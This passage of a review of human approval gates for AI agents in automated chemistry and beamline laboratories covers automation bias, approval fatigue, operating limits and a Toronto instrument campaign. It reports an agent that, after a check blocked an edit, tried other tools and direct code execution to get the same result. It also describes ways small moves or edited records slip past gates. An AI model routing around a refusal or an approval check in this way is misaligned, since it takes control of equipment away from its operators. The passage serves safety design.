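For the amounts, they subtracted the expert's figure from the agent's for every chemical in every vial, squared the differences, averaged them and took the square root. They divided the result by the range of the expert's amounts to make experiments of different sizes comparable. A perfect protocol scores 1 for steps and 0 for amounts.

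The best configuration overall used several agents with reasoning models, calculation tools and a checklist, and had an average error in amounts of about 0.03. The single-agent equivalent had the highest score for steps, at about 0.87. Reasoning made the largest difference, cutting the error in amounts by 75% in single-agent systems and 83% in multi-agent ones. The team used OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes.

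These are strong results, but an average can hide a serious error. If a protocol specifies 100 amounts, and 99 are exactly right but the last is wrong by 30% of the range, the error score is √(0.3² ÷ 100), or 0.03. An average of 0.03 could therefore mean that every protocol has one badly wrong vial. The score for steps, on the other hand, penalises some harmless differences. Several of the "wrong" steps only added water in two portions instead of one.

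AutoLabs checks each protocol before a person sees it. In guided checking, a language model goes through a list of known problems one at a time, including inconsistent units, missing delays and the wrong plate. In unguided checking, a model rereads the whole protocol and the conversation that led to it and corrects any errors it finds, repeating this up to five times. Guided checks improved the protocol's steps. Unguided checks were better for amounts, reducing the error by more than half in most configurations, but tended to add unnecessary water steps.

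Panapitiya told R&D World that the checks can repeat until "the system is confident that the protocol contains no remaining errors". That confidence is weak evidence that the protocol is correct, because a model that misunderstood the request while writing the protocol may misunderstand it again while checking. According to the paper, the checks did not eliminate the recurring errors they were designed to catch.

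Panapitiya and colleagues therefore keep a "critical human verification step before execution", partly because AutoLabs gets the robot's limits from instructions in its prompt, which a language model can overlook, especially in a long conversation. The request may also be incomplete. The agents left out cooling the samples to 25 °C afterwards about half the time when the description didn't mention it, but almost never when it did. A chemist who knows that the samples need to cool can add the missing step, whereas another pass by the same model may not. However, an expert who improved most of the protocols still missed some omitted stirring commands.

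Protocols that load successfully still need this review, because valid commands can be wrong. The robot's software accepted every file that the final version of AutoLabs produced for the first four experiments, but there were occasional problems with the fifth. All the protocols from the expert's sessions ran in a simulation where the robotic arms stay still, and the team ran the two simplest experiments on the real robot.

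AutoLabs sensibly uses conventional code, rather than a language model, for most of the last stage before release, which converts the plain-language steps into the robot's file. A chemist can therefore review readable steps with some confidence that the robot will receive the same ones. The conversion still relies on a language model for some chemical properties, such as density, so the reviewer should also see the final volumes the robot will dispense.

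### Approving one action at a time

Other systems ask for approval before specific actions. *Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) describes a control platform in testing at another part of the Advanced Light Source, a station that uses X-rays to study how materials change over time. Scientists type requests to an agent, which can read instruments, move motors and start scans. Before certain actions, the operator gets a yes/no prompt in the chat, and the agent can't proceed without a yes.

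The prompts cover motor moves above a chosen distance and disruptive commands such as aborting and resetting a scan. Smaller moves need no approval, which spares the operator many prompts, but they can add up to more than the threshold. If the threshold were 10 millimetres, an agent could make five 9-millimetre moves in the same direction and travel 45 millimetres without a prompt, unless the software also tracked the total.

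A single action can also set off many others. In May 2026, a scientist asked the Lightfall agent for an autonomous scan that moved two detector motors, each over a range from 0 to 5. The agent passed the settings to a separate program, which was set to measure ten initial points and then choose each new point based on the results so far. Approving the launch of such a scan would mean approving the two ranges, not the individual measurements, which is closer to approving the limits of a small campaign than a single action.

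Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, use a more general rule. Their software, instrMCP, connects agents to physics instruments. In laboratory use, a consent dialog appears whenever the agent tries to write to an instrument, for example to change a voltage, and the experimentalist must approve the change before it takes effect.

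The team turned this gate off for its own benchmark, using a mode called "dangerous" that grants consent automatically, so that 1,850 runs could proceed unattended. This was reasonable because the instruments were simulations built from recorded data, but the benchmark therefore provides no evidence about how well the consent dialog works.

The results give some idea of which mistakes such a dialog would miss. Errors in operating the instruments accounted for about 1.5% of the marks that agents lost, while errors in quantitative analysis accounted for about 36%. An experimentalist could approve every voltage change correctly and still reach a wrong conclusion. But operating errors matter more than these percentages suggest, because a bad command that loses an agent a few marks in simulation can destroy a sample on a real instrument.

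The Advanced Photon Source, a separate X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, has published advice in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026). The paper recommends that the software running an agent be able to require an operator's approval for tool calls that change the state of an instrument, cannot be undone, or may affect data on the host computers.

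They also recommend giving agents a few high-level tools instead of many low-level ones. To take an image, for example, an agent would call one tool with the location and scan settings rather than sending separate commands to the motors, shutter and detector. Their main reason is that agents perform more predictably this way, but it also makes approval easier. The operator sees one request to take an image at a particular place, whereas low-level tools might produce three prompts that make little sense individually. But the operator then has to trust the tool to carry out the hidden commands in the right order and within safe limits. For this reason, Du and colleagues want developers to build physical limits into the tools rather than rely on the agent to respect them.

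### What each kind of approval misses

An action-level gate does not flag steps that the agent omits. If an agent fails to cool the samples, no prompt appears, because there is no action to approve. The reviewer may see ten correct requests and not notice that an eleventh is missing. Reviewing the complete plan gives them a much better chance of catching the omission.

Plan approval has the opposite weakness, since a plan may contain a placeholder where the eventual command will contain a number. The approval also becomes outdated, because a reviewer who approves a plan at 6 p.m. doesn't know what state the equipment will be in at 3 a.m., while someone who approves an action at 3 a.m. can check the current readings first.

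Rejecting a plan before the robot starts leaves the materials untouched. But if an operator rejects the eighth action of a ten-step synthesis, the robot has already carried out the first seven, and the vials may contain a mixture that won't keep. Approval of individual actions therefore works best when the protocol includes points where it can safely pause.

For most experiments, the best compromise is probably to approve the plan and then confirm only the actions that are irreversible or depend on new numbers. The Advanced Light Source's use of Osprey comes close to this. Confirming every action makes more sense during the first runs on a new instrument, when the experiment is short and someone is there anyway.

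### Refusals and later changes

After a refusal, the agent usually revises its proposal and submits it again. This worked well in some AutoLabs sessions. In the timed experiment, the agent had added a delay that made its own timers useless, and it removed the delay when the expert objected. But in another experiment, the expert repeatedly asked it to combine the additions of one lithium salt into a single step, and it never managed to. Reviewers need a way to edit the protocol directly, or they may approve a poor version because they are tired of asking.

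A refusal also has to block other ways of achieving the same result. During testing of Lightfall, an agent tried to rename a label on a control panel, and a software check blocked the edit. The agent then tried to overwrite the panel with a different tool, and then to run code directly. The software blocked both attempts, and the agent stopped to ask the user what to do. The same behaviour would matter far more with a motor or a heater than with a label. An approval prompt on the normal "move motor" command gives little protection if the agent can move the motor by running its own code. instrMCP includes a scanner that blocks some kinds of code for similar reasons.

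Approvals can also last longer than the person intended. Lightfall lets outside programs, including other agents, request a connection. It prompts the user and rejects the request if they don't answer within a short time. That is a sound default, but one approval gives the program access for the rest of the session. The user may approve access to the beamline while knowing very little about what the program will do there.

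Agents with memory can also misapply old approvals. If a chemist approved heating to 80 °C on Monday, an agent might retrieve a note of that decision on Tuesday and treat it as permission for a different solvent. Du and colleagues warn that a "remembered approval" must not replace the actual authorization record. The control system should check that record itself instead of accepting the agent's account of it.

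After approval, a change of amount, temperature, chemical or type of instrument should normally need a new decision. Cancelling the approval after any edit would be the safest rule, but in practice it would stop runs for trivial reasons, such as using the next clean vial in a rack. A laboratory can avoid this by listing harmless substitutions in the protocol, so that the reviewer approves them with the rest.

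### What a reviewer can see in advance

A reviewer who knows what to look for can spot some mistakes in the protocol itself. One AutoLabs experiment used a stock solution containing 1% ethylene carbonate, a common battery ingredient, and several agents treated the stock as pure. For a 500-microlitre sample with 0.2% ethylene carbonate, the robot should add 100 microlitres of the stock. An agent making this mistake would specify 1 microlitre, a hundredth of the correct amount. That number looks plausible, so the reviewer has to do the calculation to notice the error. Showing the final concentration next to each volume would make it much more obvious.

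A reviewer can also spot missing steps by comparing the protocol with what they expected to find. Mistakes about vessels and devices can be harder to spot. One scientist asked the Lightfall agent to build a panel for moving samples between two chambers. The agent matched one of the requested controls to the wrong device without warning, although it flagged another match it was unsure about. The scientist corrected both. Someone less familiar with the beamline's device names could easily have accepted the matches and then moved the wrong part of the machine.

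Other problems, such as the blocked needle in the overnight campaign, arise only after the reviewer's decision. A dirty needle can also carry traces of one sample into the next. Instruments also drift, meaning their readings gradually shift while the settings stay the same. Cai and colleagues note that real instruments drift and keep their state between runs, and that their simulated instruments don't yet reproduce drift. Simulating a protocol before approval may therefore reveal an impossible command but miss all of these faults.

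Before a protocol runs, a reviewer can check whether it includes ways to detect problems that may occur during the run. Weighing a vial after a transfer can reveal a blocked needle. A blank sample, which contains everything except the substance of interest, can reveal contamination, and measuring a known reference every few hours can reveal drift. If the protocol has none of these checks, the reviewer has good grounds to send it back even when every command in it is correct.

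### Enforced gates, settings and advice

These arrangements also differ in what makes the equipment wait for an answer.

| Arrangement | What one approval covers | What makes the work wait |
|---|---|---|
| Osprey, planning mode | A plan, with the option to reject single steps | Software, if the user has turned the mode on |
| Osprey at the Advanced Light Source | A step that controls the machine | Software, under the facility's rules |
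| AutoLabs | The protocol for one experiment | A human check in the workflow |
| Lightfall | A large motor move or a disruptive command | Software, above a threshold that can be changed |
| instrMCP | A change to an instrument | Software, except in "dangerous" mode |
| Advanced Photon Source advice | A call that changes an instrument, can't be undone or may affect data | Nothing, until a developer builds it and an operator uses it |

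The Advanced Photon Source's advice is useful to system designers, but a developer who follows it exactly will still have built a confirmation mode that operators can leave off. AutoLabs commits more firmly to a human check, but the paper describes the check as part of the workflow, not as a software lock. If staff can load the file without reading it, the robot will still run.

An approval gate that depends on a setting works only while the setting is on, so it matters who can turn it off. Osprey's operators can change approval settings with typed commands during a session. This is convenient, but it may let the person the gate slows down turn it off at the end of a long shift. A laboratory that wants a binding gate should reserve control of the settings for someone else, record every change and deny the agent access to them.

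Even a gate that software enforces is a poor final safeguard, because people sometimes click yes by mistake. Pandolfi and colleagues write that Lightfall's controls "are not a primary safety mechanism". The prompts reduce accidental errors, and the logbook records who triggered each action. The motor controllers and independent interlocks protect against injury and damage by blocking unsafe commands, whether from an agent or a person. The team has not finished testing how the agent responds to requests designed to mislead it, and describes the lack of a properly tested confirmation policy as an open gap.

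## How reliably people catch errors when they approve

People sometimes approve a dangerous request by accident, but they also read one and approve it anyway, because it looks plausible or because many earlier requests were harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected the actions of a coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs software. Each tester saw one clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it.

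Most of the evidence on how reliably reviewers catch errors comes from programmers, radiologists and physicians. There doesn't seem to be a comparable study of scientists approving protocols written by AI. The existing evidence shows that reviewers miss many errors and gives some idea of when they miss them, but it can't be used to estimate how often a chemist in a self-driving laboratory would catch errors.

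### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research and calls a mammography experiment the clearest measurement of the bias.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

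Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. Correct suggestions may have helped them, which would explain part of the gap. The suggestions were also wrong more often than most hospitals would accept from a real product. But people may be even less likely to question a system that is usually right.

A closer parallel to an approval gate is a reviewer missing a problem that the machine also missed. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. The radiologists also spent less time looking at the images. A chemist may similarly read a protocol less carefully if "no problems found" appears at the top.

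People who know about AI's weaknesses can still be misled by its errors. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT's diagnoses for six invented patients, and the other half could consult the same diagnoses with deliberate errors in three of the six. The group given the errors scored 14 percentage points lower, even though using the advice was optional and, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants used it.

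The physicians still had to produce their own diagnosis. A reviewer at an approval gate is given a finished protocol and only has to approve it, so they have less reason to work out independently what it should contain.

### Habituation and loss of vigilance

Habituation means responding less to something as it repeats. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of research on computer warnings, cites an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. Some of that drop is sensible, because a familiar message takes less time to read. Habituation becomes dangerous when an approval prompt looks the same as earlier ones but lists a different temperature.

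Vigilance is the ability to keep noticing rare problems while watching for a long time. A reviewer can lose it even if every prompt looks different, because almost all of the prompts are harmless.

The Anthropic test provides some evidence of both. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a dangerous command. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

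This is a large drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start. The test also can't separate habituation from tiredness. None of the testers' own work was at risk, and a chemist whose bench might catch fire would probably pay more attention. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to explain why an automated check would replace most permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent.

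### What approval rates can and can't show

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the same article. A rate that high could mean that users approve without checking, or that most proposals are safe. If 2% of proposals are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves the other 98%. Measuring how well users review requires knowing which proposals were bad.

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it shows them. Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, because a user may just want a different approach. Still, the rate suggests that people think more carefully about a plan than about the fiftieth command they are asked to approve.

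Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was not significantly lower, at 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. More worryingly for laboratories, the 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than the others for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports from volunteers and don't explain the difference, but they are a reason to doubt that high stakes alone keep people careful.

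People who tire of prompts can also turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, a prompt had appeared but didn't show what the command would do to the files. (Some reports fall into both groups.) Laboratory software has similar settings, such as instrMCP's "dangerous" mode.

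### The nearest evidence from laboratories

*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a test of how well scientists diagnose faulty protocols, which OpenAI ran to set a standard for its AI models. Scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 biological protocols that they had used themselves. For each protocol, they wrote three questions that introduced a realistic mistake and described the failed result. Twelve other PhD experts then tried to answer the questions. The 80th percentile score was 36.4%, so roughly four in five of these experts scored that or lower.

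The experts had an advantage over a reviewer at an approval gate because they knew that something had gone wrong. But the procedures were unpublished and finding the mistakes took hands-on knowledge, so a chemist reviewing a familiar reaction should do better. The result suggests that a PhD alone may not make someone a reliable reviewer of every protocol in their field.

Many mistakes in AI-written protocols are also hard to spot. In *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026), which describes an agent for laboratory automation, most errors occurred because the agent made assumptions instead of asking the scientist. It assumed, for instance, that a balance didn't need zeroing, and the resulting protocol was valid and looked complete. The expert who overlooked missing stirring commands in AutoLabs had the same difficulty, because nothing on the screen was wrong.

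### An illustrative calculation: 200 plans

In a hypothetical laboratory, a reviewer checks 200 plans, of which 2%, or four, are dangerous. If the reviewer catches 80% of dangerous plans, an average of 0.8 get through. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%.

Now suppose the laboratory requires approval of every action instead of every plan, with 20 actions per plan. The reviewer answers 4,000 prompts, and each of the four dangers appears in one of them. If the reviewer catches only 50% of the dangers, two get through on average, and the chance that at least one does is 94%.

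| | Approving plans | Approving actions |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 200 | 4,000 |
| Dangers among them | 4 | 4 |
| Share caught | 80% | 50% |
| Dangers missed, on average | 0.8 | 2 |
| Time per decision | 6 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Total reviewing time | 20 hours | 33 hours |

The reviewer works 13 hours longer and misses two and a half times as many dangers. If prompts increased because the laboratory ran 20 times as many experiments, with 2% still dangerous, there would be 80 dangers and the reviewer would miss 40.

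Both catch rates are generous. At the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's test, about 3.5 of the four dangers would pass. Reviewers may also spend less than thirty seconds on each prompt. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who approved every action of a simulated AI assistant took about eight seconds per action. At that speed, a reviewer would finish the 4,000 prompts in about nine hours, but would be unlikely to still catch half of the dangers.

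### When fewer approvals are safer

Approving plans is safer in this example partly because every danger is visible in the plan. Suppose instead that two of the four dangers depend on numbers that the software picks during the run. The plan reviewer would miss both of those and, on average, 0.4 of the other two, for a total of 2.4, while the reviewer of individual actions would miss only two. With these catch rates, approving plans is safer only if more than 62.5% of the dangers are visible in the plan, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%, the share that the reviewer of individual actions catches.

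More prompts would also help if the same danger appeared in several of them. If each look were independent, a reviewer with a 50% chance of catching the danger each time would miss it in all of three prompts only 12.5% of the time. But someone who doesn't know that a solvent boils at 35 °C will probably miss the problem all three times.

Approving the plan and later confirming new numbers works better than either method alone. Confirming one number per plan adds 200 short decisions, which take less than two hours in total. If the reviewer catches 80% of the dangers visible at each stage, the average number missed returns to 0.8, even though half of all the dangers were invisible in the plan. The laboratory has to pick the right number to confirm.

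Cutting the number of prompts without improving the remaining ones can let more errors through. In Yan's experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry each supervised 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action. Another first set "allow", "ask" or "never" rules for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of unrequested actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower in this group.

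Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left the decision to a later prompt. When those prompts appeared, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. Perhaps they assumed that their rules had already dealt with anything serious. The unrequested actions were mild, such as buying travel insurance, and Yan did not assign every participant at random, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a laboratory. The result is still good evidence against judging a gate by how few prompts it produces.

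Programmers can let an agent work without asking for approval inside a sandbox, an isolated area where its mistakes can't affect anything important. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. Chemists mostly lack this option. They can let an agent experiment freely in a simulator, but they can't unmix real reagents once a robot has combined them.

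### Ways to improve a review

Having the agent explain its choices doesn't reliably help people catch errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. It also reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check. Making protocols easy to check is therefore a better use of effort than making the agent more persuasive.

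One way to help reviewers catch errors is to show them only what has changed since the last approved version. A reviewer who might skim 90 familiar lines can study three altered ones properly. In a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who inspected such comparisons for code were less likely to approve four types of risky action without close review. This is only a correlation, and careful developers may simply be more likely to inspect comparisons.

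The method also has a weakness in chemistry, where a change can make an unchanged step dangerous. If an agent replaces toluene with diethyl ether, which boils at 35 °C, the comparison shows the new solvent but not the unchanged instruction to heat the sealed vial to 80 °C, which is now the main hazard. The display should include every step that a change affects, and someone should occasionally read the whole protocol in case the approved version was wrong.

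A laboratory can measure how reliably its reviewers catch errors by planting some. The software occasionally shows a reviewer a protocol with a known mistake, records the decision and blocks the protocol from reaching the robot. The laboratory needs a fair number of these tests, because a reviewer who catches 16 out of 20 errors has a measured rate of 80% but a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 94%. The planted errors also need to resemble real ones, since a reviewer who spots absurd temperatures may still miss a balance that nobody zeroed.

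Planted errors can also be used to test an AI checker. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, planted five errors in organic chemistry problems and asked ChatGPT to evaluate them. It found three on the first request and the other two, which involved the amount of oxidant and the scale of the experiment, only on the second. Five errors are too few to give a catch rate, but a mistake in scale can cause a fire in an otherwise safe reaction.

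A second human reviewer can help a great deal if the two work independently. In the 200-plan example, a second person who also catches 80% would reduce the missed dangers from 0.8 to 0.16 and take another 20 hours. If that person tends to miss some of the same dangers as the first reviewer, and catches only half of what the first one missed, 0.4 would still be missed. The two reviewers should therefore record their decisions separately. *LabCompiler* (2026) describes a good procedure, although its purpose was to grade AI answers for a benchmark. Two biologists scored each answer independently, without seeing the scores that AI judges had given it.

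An AI model is a cheaper second reviewer than a person, but it raises many false alarms. In tests reported in *BioPRM* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6-luna flagged 75% of biology protocols that contained an error and 43% of those that did not. With those rates, a checker would flag three of the four dangerous plans among the 200, and about 84 safe ones. The reviewer would get about 87 warnings, only three of them about dangerous plans, and would soon start to ignore them.

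A graded warning may work better. The preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT's advice on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, averaged across models from three different companies or families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a wide plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure, but it is the best evidence that changing the display can improve a reviewer's judgement.

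Expertise also helps people catch errors. When the AI was wrong in the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong more than half the time. The expertise has to match the protocol, so a laboratory that runs both polymer chemistry and virus work needs different approvers for each.

### The case for an imperfect reviewer

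A reviewer who misses most dangers can still add value to an automated check, but only by catching some that the check misses. Anthropic's test allows a rough count of these catches. The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers caught six of the 116 it missed.

The testers tended to miss the same commands as the machine, so adding them as reviewers would have raised the overall catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If human and machine errors had been unrelated, the testers would have caught 13.6% of the 116 commands the machine missed, or about 16.

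That is a small benefit for answering dozens of prompts a day, but a person in a laboratory has more chances to pick up information the machine lacks. The testers and the automated check both evaluated commands on a computer. A chemist may know that the fume hood has been weak since Tuesday, or that the new vials crack when heated, and neither fact appears in the protocol. A laboratory can test whether this knowledge makes a difference by giving the reviewer and the automated check the same planted errors, including some that depend on the state of the room, and counting those that only the reviewer catches.

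## Approving limits for a whole campaign

A reviewer can approve the limits of a campaign once instead of responding to hundreds of prompts. The software can then run any experiment within those limits.

Approving limits for a whole campaign leaves the reviewer much more time for each decision. The 200 plans in the earlier calculation took 20 hours to review one by one. If they all belonged to one campaign, the reviewer could spend two hours on its limits and still save 18. But a missing limit does more damage than an error in one plan, because it leaves all 200 experiments unprotected.

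### Writing limits as a set of permitted states

In *Safe-SDL*, the operational design domain (ODD) is the set of laboratory states that satisfy every limit:

C = {x ∈ X : cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i from 1 to m}

Here X contains every state the laboratory could be in, and m is the number of limits. As in the earlier temperature example, a state x satisfies limit i when cᵢ(x) is zero or negative. The limits can cover equipment ratings, areas a robotic arm must stay out of, the order of steps, and which chemicals may come into contact.

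Take a chemist who wants to compare oxidants in sealed 2-millilitre vials. The temperature T must not exceed 80 °C. The volume of liquid V must not exceed 1.5 millilitres, which leaves some room for expansion. The vials may contain only substances from a list of ten. As functions, these limits are:

c₁(x) = T − 80

c₂(x) = V − 1.5

c₃(x) = the number of substances in the vial that are not on the list

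The software then proposes four vials.

| Proposed vial | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 °C, 1.2 ml, all substances listed | −10 | −0.3 | 0 | Permitted |
| 70 °C, 1.8 ml, all substances listed | −10 | 0.3 | 0 | Refused |
| 60 °C, 1.0 ml, one unlisted solvent | −20 | −0.5 | 1 | Refused |
| 25 °C, 1.0 ml, bleach and hydrochloric acid, both listed | −55 | −0.5 | 0 | Permitted |

A vial has to satisfy all three limits, so a wide margin on temperature can't make up for too much liquid.

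The fourth vial has the widest temperature margin in the table but is the most dangerous. It combines bleach and hydrochloric acid, which release chlorine, a toxic gas that would also build up pressure in the vial. The chemist had good reasons to list both, since bleach is a cheap oxidant and the acid adjusts the acidity of other mixtures, but nobody wrote a rule against combining them.

### Limits on combinations

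A list of ten reagents contains 45 possible pairs. Someone who approves the list reads ten names but also approves every pair that no other limit excludes.

The chemist can add a table of forbidden pairs and a fourth function, c₄(x), which counts the forbidden pairs in any one container. The vial of bleach and acid now gives c₄ = 1, so the software rejects it. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a system that rejects hazardous combinations before the experiment runs. Its ODD includes compatibility tables like this one, container volumes, and maximum stirring speeds.

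Because the rule applies to "any one container", bleach in one vial and acid in another don't break it. But the robot may rinse both into the same waste bottle, where they react. The software can use the table to catch this only if it tracks the contents of the waste bottle as well as the vials.

The chemist also has to decide what to do about pairs that nobody has tested. For example, 30 of the 45 pairs might be known to be safe and five known to be hazardous, leaving ten unknown. Permitting the unknown pairs defeats much of the purpose of the table. Refusing them is safer, but it stops the software from exploring them. *Safe-SDL* acknowledges that fixed limits have this problem, since they confine a laboratory to conditions that people have already studied. A reasonable compromise is to let the pairs known to be safe run and hold the unknown ones for a person's approval.

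Even a complete table of pairs would leave gaps, because amounts and the order of mixing also matter. Chemists dilute concentrated sulfuric acid by adding it slowly to water, because adding water to the acid can make the mixture boil and spatter.

The table is also useless if a bottle contains the wrong substance. *Safe-SDL* lists incidents in self-driving laboratories, including overheated reactions, robot collisions and incompatible combinations caused by misidentified materials. It attributes such incidents mainly to gaps in the ODD, inadequate sensors and poor checking of AI-written procedures. The list has no numbers, so it is evidence that these accidents happen, but not of how often they happen.

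Missing limits are hard to detect in advance. *Safe-SDL* proposes measuring the share of a laboratory's intended work that it can carry out safely within its ODD, and how often the software wrongly flags a safe operation. A laboratory could do well on both metrics even if its limits didn't prohibit mixing bleach with acid. *Safe-SDL* also proposes tracking the incident rate, but this would reveal the missing limit only after an accident.

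An agent can help draft the limits, but it may overlook a hazard in the draft and again when it designs the experiments. *LABSHIELD* (2026), which tests AI models on laboratory safety, reports that they still have significant trouble interpreting complex risks. A chemist should therefore work out the forbidden combinations before looking at the agent's draft.

### The Toronto agent

Yimeng Liu and colleagues at the University of Toronto tried campaign approval on a real instrument. Their November 2026 paper, *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, describes the trial in unusual detail, including a mistake the team made in handling the limits.

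The instrument separates the substances in a sample by liquid chromatography and identifies them by mass spectrometry. Each measurement takes one injection of the sample. The team wanted to find the best way to make an azo compound, a type of molecule common in dyes, from the simpler molecule p-toluidine. They tested six oxidant systems at four concentrations each, plus four controls, using 28 wells on one plate.

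The agent proposed this set of reactions, and experimental chemists reviewed it. People then added the reagents by hand, left the reactions to run for 16 hours and stopped them chemically. The reactions were over before the agent measured anything. It chose which well to measure next, interpreted the result and decided whether to repeat a measurement.

Before the campaign, the agent drafted a set of limits from the researcher's request. They covered the objective, the score for comparing wells, the instrument method, the injection volume, the maximum number of injections, and the wells the agent could use. The software checked that the instrument could run the method, then displayed the proposal in the chat with buttons to approve or deny it. After a denial, the agent could revise the proposal and ask again.

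The researcher also had to turn on a switch labelled "Agent execution". Keeping this switch separate from the approval is sensible because a researcher can suspend the agent without having to approve the limits again.

But while the switch is on, the agent can also submit single injections outside any campaign, and it made 11 of these before the researcher approved the limits. A blank sample used while developing the method also fell outside the campaign. None of these 12 injections counted towards the budget, so the budget didn't cap the total use of the instrument.

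Once the campaign began, software checked every request. On the laboratory server, it confirmed that the campaign was active, the well was on the approved list and not already waiting, the budget had not run out and the method matched the approved one. A second program, on the computer that controls the instrument, checked the method against its own list and confirmed that the instrument was available. The agent had no other route to the instrument. (The researcher also had an emergency stop, which the team did not test during the campaign.)

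### What the checks stopped

The agent made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them. Three repeated an identical call, and three requested a well that was already in the queue. Two were attempts to start a campaign that already existed, which would have created a second set of limits for the same experiment. Two more conflicted with another session using the instrument. One was made when the queue was full, and one requested an injection before the researcher had enabled execution.

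In the last case, the agent posted its request in the chat for the researcher to review. It also adjusted to the other refusals, because each came with an explanation.

All 12 occurred in the first 52 minutes. They are good evidence that software can stop an agent from duplicating work or competing for an instrument. The evidence that it can enforce the campaign limits is much weaker, because the agent never tried to break them, whether by using an unapproved method or by exceeding the budget. A laboratory could test the limits by submitting requests that should fail, such as one for an unapproved well and one for an injection beyond the budget.

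The refusal rate of about 2.6% is also a poor measure of how often the agent behaved badly. The campaign included only 20 injections, so most of the 465 calls must have been for other tasks, such as reading and analysing data.

Approving limits for the whole campaign saved a good deal of waiting. In the longest stretch without a message from the researcher, 8 hours and 27 minutes, the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. With a gate before each injection, someone would have had to respond 13 times during those hours or leave the instrument idle.

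The scientific results were fairly sound too. The campaign produced usable data from 26 of the 28 wells, and the agent flagged the other two as failed sample transfers. It ranked potassium permanganate as the best oxidant by a wide margin, and a separate analysis of the same measurements gave the same result.

### A limit that changed after approval

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new number went into the campaign record without passing through the approval step.

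The software compares each request with whatever limit is in the record, so anyone who can edit the record can change what the agent may do, even if they lack the authority to approve a campaign. In this case, the researcher had the authority to approve the change, and ten extra injections posed little danger. The campaign used exactly 20, so the original limit would have been enough.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of their design. The agent's tools don't let it change the approved limits, but the service that runs the agent also stores the campaign record. A fault in that service, or a carelessly added tool, could remove the separation between the agent and the record.

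The edit changed the objective as well as the budget. The original objective was to find the well with the most product within a limited budget. Once the researcher had asked for every well, the agent could still choose the order and the repeats, but it could no longer decide which wells to skip. A new approval panel would have let the researcher confirm the new objective along with the larger budget, and it would have taken very little time because the researcher was already at the keyboard.

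The software can keep such edits from taking effect by computing a short code, or checksum, from the limits when the researcher approves them, and recomputing it before each injection. If someone has edited the limits, the checksums don't match, and the agent's requests fail until a person approves the new version. The original checksum has to be stored where neither the agent nor ordinary users can change it.

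### How the budget changed the search

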